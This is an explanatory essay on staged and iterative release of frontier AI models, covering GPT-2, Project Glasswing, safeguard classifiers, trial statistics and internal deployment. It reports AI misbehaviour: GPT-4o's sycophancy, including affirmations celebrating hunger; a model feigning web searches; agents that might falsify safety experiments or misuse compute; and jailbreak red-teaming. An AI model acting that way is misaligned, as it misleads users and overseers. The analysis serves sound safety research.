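Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right about 95% of the time on posts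 of either kind, it will flag about five human posts for every machine-written one. OpenAI released the full model and the detector anyway, and acknowledged that the detector would also help people evade detection.

OpenAI looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no one sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had died down by mid-May. They concede that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't usually plan on public forums.

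Meanwhile, by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, while students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy replication was. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2. By November, other organisations had released larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was finishing its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. The last three months of delay therefore probably did little to protect the public.

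OpenAI also found that sharing a model privately was slow, because every agreement needed detailed negotiation, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, which is roughly how the access programmes of 2026 work.

### The charge of hype

In 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from researchers while giving selected news outlets a demonstration. Many AI researchers thought the company was exaggerating the model's danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

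Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, replied that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He has a stake, but the record partly supports him. A company interested only in publicity had little reason to spend nine months on partner studies and then publish results that made its product look less dangerous. The critics were right that GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, but OpenAI had much better evidence for that in November than in February. To get that evidence, it made people wait nine months for a text generator whose output often became incoherent.

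### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3. From June 2020, it offered the model through an API and kept the weights private, so it could monitor how customers used it. Two years later, it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". This is a strong argument for allowing some real use early, since testers mostly look for the problems they expect.

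OpenAI calls its general approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, improving the safeguards and repeating the process with the next system. Staged release differs in that it divides the release of a single model into steps. A company can do both, or it can deploy iteratively while releasing each model to everyone at once.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the approach by saying that the company now expects artificial general intelligence to arrive through a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and people also get time to adapt. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 according to a different view, in which artificial general intelligence arrives as a sudden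 jump. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the jump, and they should treat weak systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need.

Brundage praised most of the post but objected to its account of the GPT-2 release. According to Nolan, he argued that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. The 2019 report supports him on the reasoning, since OpenAI was using smaller models to learn about larger ones. However, the company's description fits February 2019 somewhat better, when it was withholding the larger versions and had not yet announced any stages.

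He was more worried about the burden of proof. He argued that if OpenAI now regards its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, nobody will act on concerns without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology is improving exponentially, a company that responds only to effects it can already see will respond too late.

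Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, but he doubted that this would always be true of OpenAI's models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. OpenAI had partly addressed this concern in its post, where it said it may limit a model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs if the risks become unacceptable.

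*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's most recent evidence for iterative deployment, describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and let staff back in. This is good evidence for a small, closely watched stage, but it does little to support a wide release, because OpenAI learned all of this without giving the model to the public.

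### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the kind of large jump that worried Trager. Anthropic had tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

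Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity. The partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic provided up to $100 million worth of use. It wanted to learn from the limited stage, and also to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, before relying on them for a model like Mythos.

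Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these and 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs lagged far behind in *open-source* software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself:

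| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Finding flaws had become easy, but there were too few people to check and fix them.

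Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record about five months after the launch. It listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed. That is under 1%, but the total includes thousands of findings that nobody had yet checked. Of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, about 9% were fixed. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that the numbers were inconsistent, since Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

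The limited stage therefore helped large companies that could repair their own code a good deal, but it helped the volunteers who maintain widely used software much less. It was also short, as Anthropic released a public model of the same class after 63 days. The software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details.

Critics again complained that the release was a bid for publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but he thought the caution was justified this time (Willison 2026,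 *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He noted that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already begun receiving good AI-written reports of flaws.

The evidence of danger is better here than it was for GPT-2, because AISI, which doesn't sell the model, had watched it take over a simulated company network. Schneier may still be right that other models find flaws about as well, but the largest measured differences were in exploiting flaws, which matters more to an attacker than finding them.

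### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos publicly. Eighteen days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had expanded access from a handful of approved organisations to everyone in less than three months.

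One model can be at different stages of release for different people. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation*, training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, which doesn't have this block on hacking. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry block but keep the hacking block.

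Findings about the earlier models shaped these safeguards. Mythos-class models were good at many parts of a cyberattack, so Anthropic made the classifiers cover attacks in general, not just exploit writing. Its earlier biology filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. But the new models, with no special training, beat specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy designers need that skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic was no longer sure the narrow filters were enough, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests. According to IntuitionLabs, an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' requests for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

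Most of this came from Anthropic's own testing, not from watching its partners. The partners and maintainers mainly taught Anthropic how quickly defenders could cope with reports of flaws. In early June, it invited about 150 more organisations to join.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards to test whether the safeguards were ready. In more than 1,000 hours, the outsiders found no *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. This standard is reasonable, but lower than reliably preventing misuse. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the standard, though it stood to earn money from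 the release.

Anthropic soon had to suspend both models for a time, but it kept the two-part arrangement. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and offered Mythos 5.2, again the same model, to organisations that passed a check. It then paused further general releases at the end of the month. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes to access, a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Security teams can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation to Glasswing.

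### Who gets in first

Releasing a model to a few partners first gives them an advantage. Glasswing's first members included some of the richest companies in the world, and they could secure their products with a model that smaller competitors couldn't use. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Starting with them made sense because a flaw in Windows or Amazon's servers affects far more people than a flaw in a small firm's app. The same reason applies equally to volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code, but they needed help fixing flaws more than they needed more reports of flaws.

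According to Neowin, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, whereas Anthropic chose only a few partners. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, people who prove their identity and purpose get fewer refusals, though the safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI offered the more permissive successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure first. A wide programme is fairer and gets more software repaired, but it also gives criminals more chances to gain access under a false identity.

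*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. That would make favouritism less likely and bring in a wider range of uses. It would also help with the problem of testers keeping quiet about bad results because they think the developer will cut off their access. A board would need to work fast, though, since only nine weeks passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

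### Rivals who catch up

Holding back a model delays access to its capabilities only until a competitor releases a comparable one. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after Fable 5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as roughly comparable to Fable. Moonshot released the model's weights within weeks.

The gap was wider in hacking. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3 completed a simulated network attack but failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best models in the comparison, with their safeguards switched off, completed 20 of the 41 on average. According to The Decoder, AISI had earlier estimated that open-weights models were four to seven months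 behind the leaders, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

A limited stage is still worth having because four to seven months is long enough to repair many flaws, but the lead is shrinking. A public release may shrink it further. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of improving K3 by training it on Fable's best answers. If that is true, Anthropic lost some of the time it had gained by restricting Mythos Preview when it put Fable on sale.

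### When staging adds little

A developer whose other safeguards are good may not gain much from stages. Suppose its testers bring out all of a model's dangerous abilities and add a safety buffer in case they underestimate any, and its filters and monitoring stop attempts at misuse. A narrow first release would then reveal nothing that the developer didn't know or couldn't already handle. Stages also matter less when a new model can do little that existing ones can't, which is true of many releases.

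This is a good argument against staging every minor upgrade. A developer could take a simpler precaution, such as withholding further training and the most powerful agent software for the first few weeks, or allowing them only for a small group that it watches closely. Even that is hard to enforce, because customers usually build their own agent software around a model.

The argument is much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which was a large advance and arrived before Anthropic had adequate safeguards. The argument also covers only one purpose of a stage, which is to find faults in the model. Glasswing gave other people time to repair their software, and even perfect safeguards on Anthropic's model would not have protected that software from a rival's model.

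### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stage the release, but it can run the model on its own servers first. Moonshot did this with K3, leaving up to 11 days between the hosted launch and the planned publication of the weights. That was enough time for AISI and CAISI to do a preliminary assessment, in which K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights anyway. AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

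Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. Moonshot began selling the model through its apps and API in late October and released the weights by 4 November. One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can check the developer's numbers, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could do this before the weights were released.

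Removing dangerous material before publication is the right kind of safeguard for an open model, because users can't switch it off as they can a filter. But they can restore some of the ability by training the model further. This may be easier with K3.1 Pro than with a model that was never trained on such material. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as the K3 base with new post-training, so the removal probably didn't affect what K3 had already learned in pre-training. Most of the improvement over K3 remained after the removal, so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a model considerably better at hacking than the one the two governments' testers examined in July.

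## What a trial stage can and cannot reveal

Usually, nothing terrible happens in the first stage. How reassuring this is depends on how many conversations the trial included, who had them and whether anyone would have recognised harm. Of these, only the effect of the number of conversations can be calculated with a simple formula.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including a failure. That is far below the roughly 90% detection rate a trial needed to beat immediate release in the earlier worked example. A billion conversations after full release would contain about a thousand failures.

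A developer with a clean trial wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the highest p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and it works well for n above 30. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained it to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

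| Conversations in the trial | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest failure rate after a clean trial (95% bound) | Failures at that rate in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

These figures hold only if someone notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, the trial needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of detecting one. A trial also finds rare failures by letting them happen, and a trial of three million conversations would contain three failures on average. Three failures would be acceptable if the model gave bad restaurant advice, but not if it helped someone with a biological weapon.

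The 3/n figure is a pessimistic bound, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. Two standard ways of representing complete ignorance about p give averages of about 1/n and 1/(2n) after a clean trial, so the bound is three to six times as high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can cause problems in later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining the bounds for several risks makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if a trial of 100,000 conversations shows none of twenty kinds of failure, adding the twenty bounds gives 60 in 100,000. Since none of the twenty occurred, the rule of three can instead be applied once to all of them together, which gives a bound of 3 in 100,000.

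### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A clean trial contains more information than the rule of three uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still comply once in 10,000 tries. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the request, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

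Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of requests grows. If that probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies k by roughly the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries (k = 4), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries (k = 3). The factor is then 3/4, so the forecast for 10,000 requests is k = 2.25, or a success rate of about 0.6%. The forecast rises to about 2% for 100,000 requests and 5% for a million. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They based the method on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods.

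The test of the method used 100,000 model-written requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Small samples of these requests were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

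Jones and colleagues also found that many individually unlikely failures could add up to a high overall risk. In a separate experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, telling it, for example, to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then forecast how likely it would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in real work.

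The method can warn of a failure that testers have not seen, which makes it more useful than the rule of three when one failure would be very harmful. However, Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousandfold increase in requests, far too small an increase to reach the billions that popular models receive each day. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

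### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
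3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs.
5. If the company releases the model, count again in real conversations and compare.

They applied the replay to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most of the replay's estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

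For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. The forecasts were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the kinds a developer most needs to know about.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay software and the live product. They established only after the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour, that the same technique would have revealed it before release.

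Replay is especially difficult for agents because an unreleased agent with access to real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. When replaying coding work by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A model given a real session and an imitation, and asked to pick the real one, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

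Replay gives a developer good evidence about common, known failures before a trial begins, but it doesn't replace the trial. The users never see the new replies, so nobody learns how they would have reacted. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain only what people thought worth asking an older model, so they would reveal little about a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, whose new abilities gave people new things to ask for.

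### How large the next step can be

Software companies often widen a release on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, can spread an update over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes setting a *risk budget* instead. The company sets a limit on the total harm it will accept from the rollout and a maximum acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. It measures harm by comparing users who have the update with similar users who don't.

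Before each stage, the company estimates how much of the budget remains. It also gives the stage a share of the permitted risk. With ten equal stages and a 5% overall limit, each stage gets about 0.5%. The company then admits the largest group of m users for which

μm + z√(τ²m² + σ²m) ≤ remaining budget

Here μ is the estimated average harm per user, τ is the uncertainty in that average, σ measures how much results vary from user to user, and z is about 2.57 for a 0.5% risk. This simplified version leaves out uncertainty about the harm done in earlier stages. Suppose the remaining budget is 500, μ is zero and σ² is 20. If τ is 1, the company can admit 184 users. If more data reduce τ to 0.25, it can admit 634, although its best estimate of the harm hasn't changed.

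Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 rollouts in each of several settings, with a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. In four settings, rollouts exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time. The method failed in a fifth, where the update became more harmful at every stage, because the method sizes each step using results from earlier ones. Li and colleagues also compared the method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched what the method would have chosen with one.

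This approach suits harms that are small, frequent and measurable, such as wrong answers to customers. It is far more restrictive when a single failure would use up the whole budget. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% chance of one such failure in the next stage and has just finished a trial of 100,000 clean conversations. If it uses the rule of three, the next stage can have only about 1,700 conversations. If it instead assumes that all failure rates were equally likely before the trial, the limit is about 5,300.

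Both limits are far smaller than the trial the developer has just completed, though a staged release is meant to expand. A clean trial therefore can't by itself justify expansion when one failure would be catastrophic. The developer needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers.

### When the sample misleads

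All these calculations assume that early use resembles later use. If a failure affects only teenagers and the trial admits only adults, no number of conversations will reveal it. Choosing users at random helps, and software companies usually do so, but a developer that admits only trusted users will learn mostly about ordinary faults. To learn about misuse, it has to pay outsiders to attack the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

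Attackers also change the failure rate. During the trial, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may come up by accident once in a million uses. Once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it, and it may work nearly every time.

Other harms take time to develop, so a one-week trial can't show what happens to a person after six months, even if it covers three million conversations. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists emotional dependence, loss of skills and the replacement of human company among the harms that only continuous monitoring can reveal. It recommends comparing each age group with its own normal behaviour, because longer sessions may be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents.

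Conversations in a trial are not independent. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and the correlation between conversations by the same person is 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 4,800 independent ones. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 62 in 100,000 instead of 3. Admitting more people is therefore often more informative than letting the same people use the model more.

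### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it too agreeable. OpenAI missed this serious fault because its trial measured whether users liked the new version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) under control.

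Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

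OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had led to a test that could block a launch.

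The rollout of the updated ChatGPT model began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

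By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new faults. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three to five days.

A larger live comparison would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. People often enjoy agreement, at least at first, so more ratings would only have measured that early approval more precisely. A longer trial might have helped. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

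The episode gives some support to OpenAI's view that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI noticed this problem within three days and could reverse the update because the model ran on the company's servers. But the expert testers had noticed something wrong before the launch, and waiting a week to investigate would have done little harm. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the ratings look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates, in which volunteers would comment directly on the model. Such comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure and that don't show up in a count of thumbs-up ratings.

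### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much longer experience of trials that miss harms. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of a trial's 1,000 patients could still affect up to 3 in every 1,000 people who take the drug.

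Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. New safety problems led to official action on 71 of them, or 32%, and the first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The actions were 61 new warnings of the most serious kind, 59 safety announcements and only 3 withdrawals. For most affected drugs, the later evidence changed how doctors should use the drug but did not show that the FDA should have rejected it.

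Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had later problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, and those with accelerated approval at 2.2 times. Rushed decisions may be a cause, though the drugs that regulators hurry may also differ from the rest. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). This figure isn't directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because most of the actions were ordinary warnings that Downing and colleagues did not count.

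A delay of 4.2 years would be far too long for AI, since developers would have replaced the model several times by then. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw a more useful lesson from reports of problems with medical products already on sale. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dose for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Reports that some medical devices worked worse for some racial groups led to new guidance on whom to include in trials. AI developers could improve their tests in the same way if people reported failures consistently.

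Some writers also want to borrow the drug approval system. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies study their products thoroughly because they can't sell them otherwise, while large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering approval rules for frontier models. Among opponents, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) says that the FDA has held back promising medicines, and the Cato Institute (2026) fears that an AI regulator would punish companies the government dislikes. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing in July 2026.

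The FDA's record supports the AI Now Institute's point about incentives, but it shows that even a strict approval process would miss many harms. Approval would also be harder to apply to AI because a frontier model has no fixed use, whereas a drug has a particular medical use and a limited range of doses, even if doctors sometimes prescribe it for other purposes. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model can also answer the same question differently each time.

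*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) adds that a drug usually has a stable composition, whereas AI systems keep changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name. It expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance.

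## The stage before release: models in use inside the company

A developer's own staff often work with a frontier model before selected customers try it, sometimes for weeks, and staging public access does not limit this internal use. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February 2026. That was 42 days before it announced the limited release to Glasswing's partners, and 105 days before the public could use a model of the same class.

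Internal use can also be riskier than early use by customers. An agent that helps to build AI has to run code on the company's computers and read its files, and it may be working on the model that will replace it. The developer can cut off a customer's agent if it misbehaves, but an agent inside the developer's own systems may be able to interfere with the tools for stopping it.

AI companies already give agents a good deal of their research work. OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A hidden fault in a model used this way could affect much of the company's research before anyone outside the company has tried the model.

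### Risks and minimum measures

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety research organisation Apollo Research warned of two dangers when companies use AI systems internally. A company could lose control of a system doing AI research, or a few people could use such systems to gain power without anyone outside the company noticing.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, examined the first danger more closely after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They describe how agents with goals of their own could corrupt training data, falsify safety experiments or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. Agents could also use the company's computers for work that nobody had approved. The workshop agreed on four measures, each with a deadline that depends on what AI agents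 can do:

| Before agents can do this | Developers should |
|---|---|
| Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Understand in detail how they train, test and safeguard their models, even if agents do the work |
| Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power |
| Rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, with little computing power or human help | Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally |
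| Rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, with little computing power or human help | Stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing their most important software |

A company reaches the first deadline when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half its software engineers and researchers. Companies won't test this directly, so they would have to judge from indirect signs, such as how much of their code is written by agents. The later deadline concerns AI that could, within about a year, become able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether AI will ever improve that quickly.

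They also warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In 2025 they projected that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, and METR already measured about that length in November 2026. Governments had little chance to prepare either, since in 2025 the British and American testing institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track models in internal use.

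### A 24-hour review at Anthropic

Early training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. The model passed, and internal use began.

A bad result could have kept the model away from those systems. In a day, testers can run thousands of short tests in parallel, but they can't watch a job that lasts a week or anticipate everything employees will ask for. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken a few problematic actions, and that it had found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally. It still considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. However, it judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than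 for earlier models, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Reviews like this have become more important as AI does more of the research. In April, Anthropic concluded that AI was not yet compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

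### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

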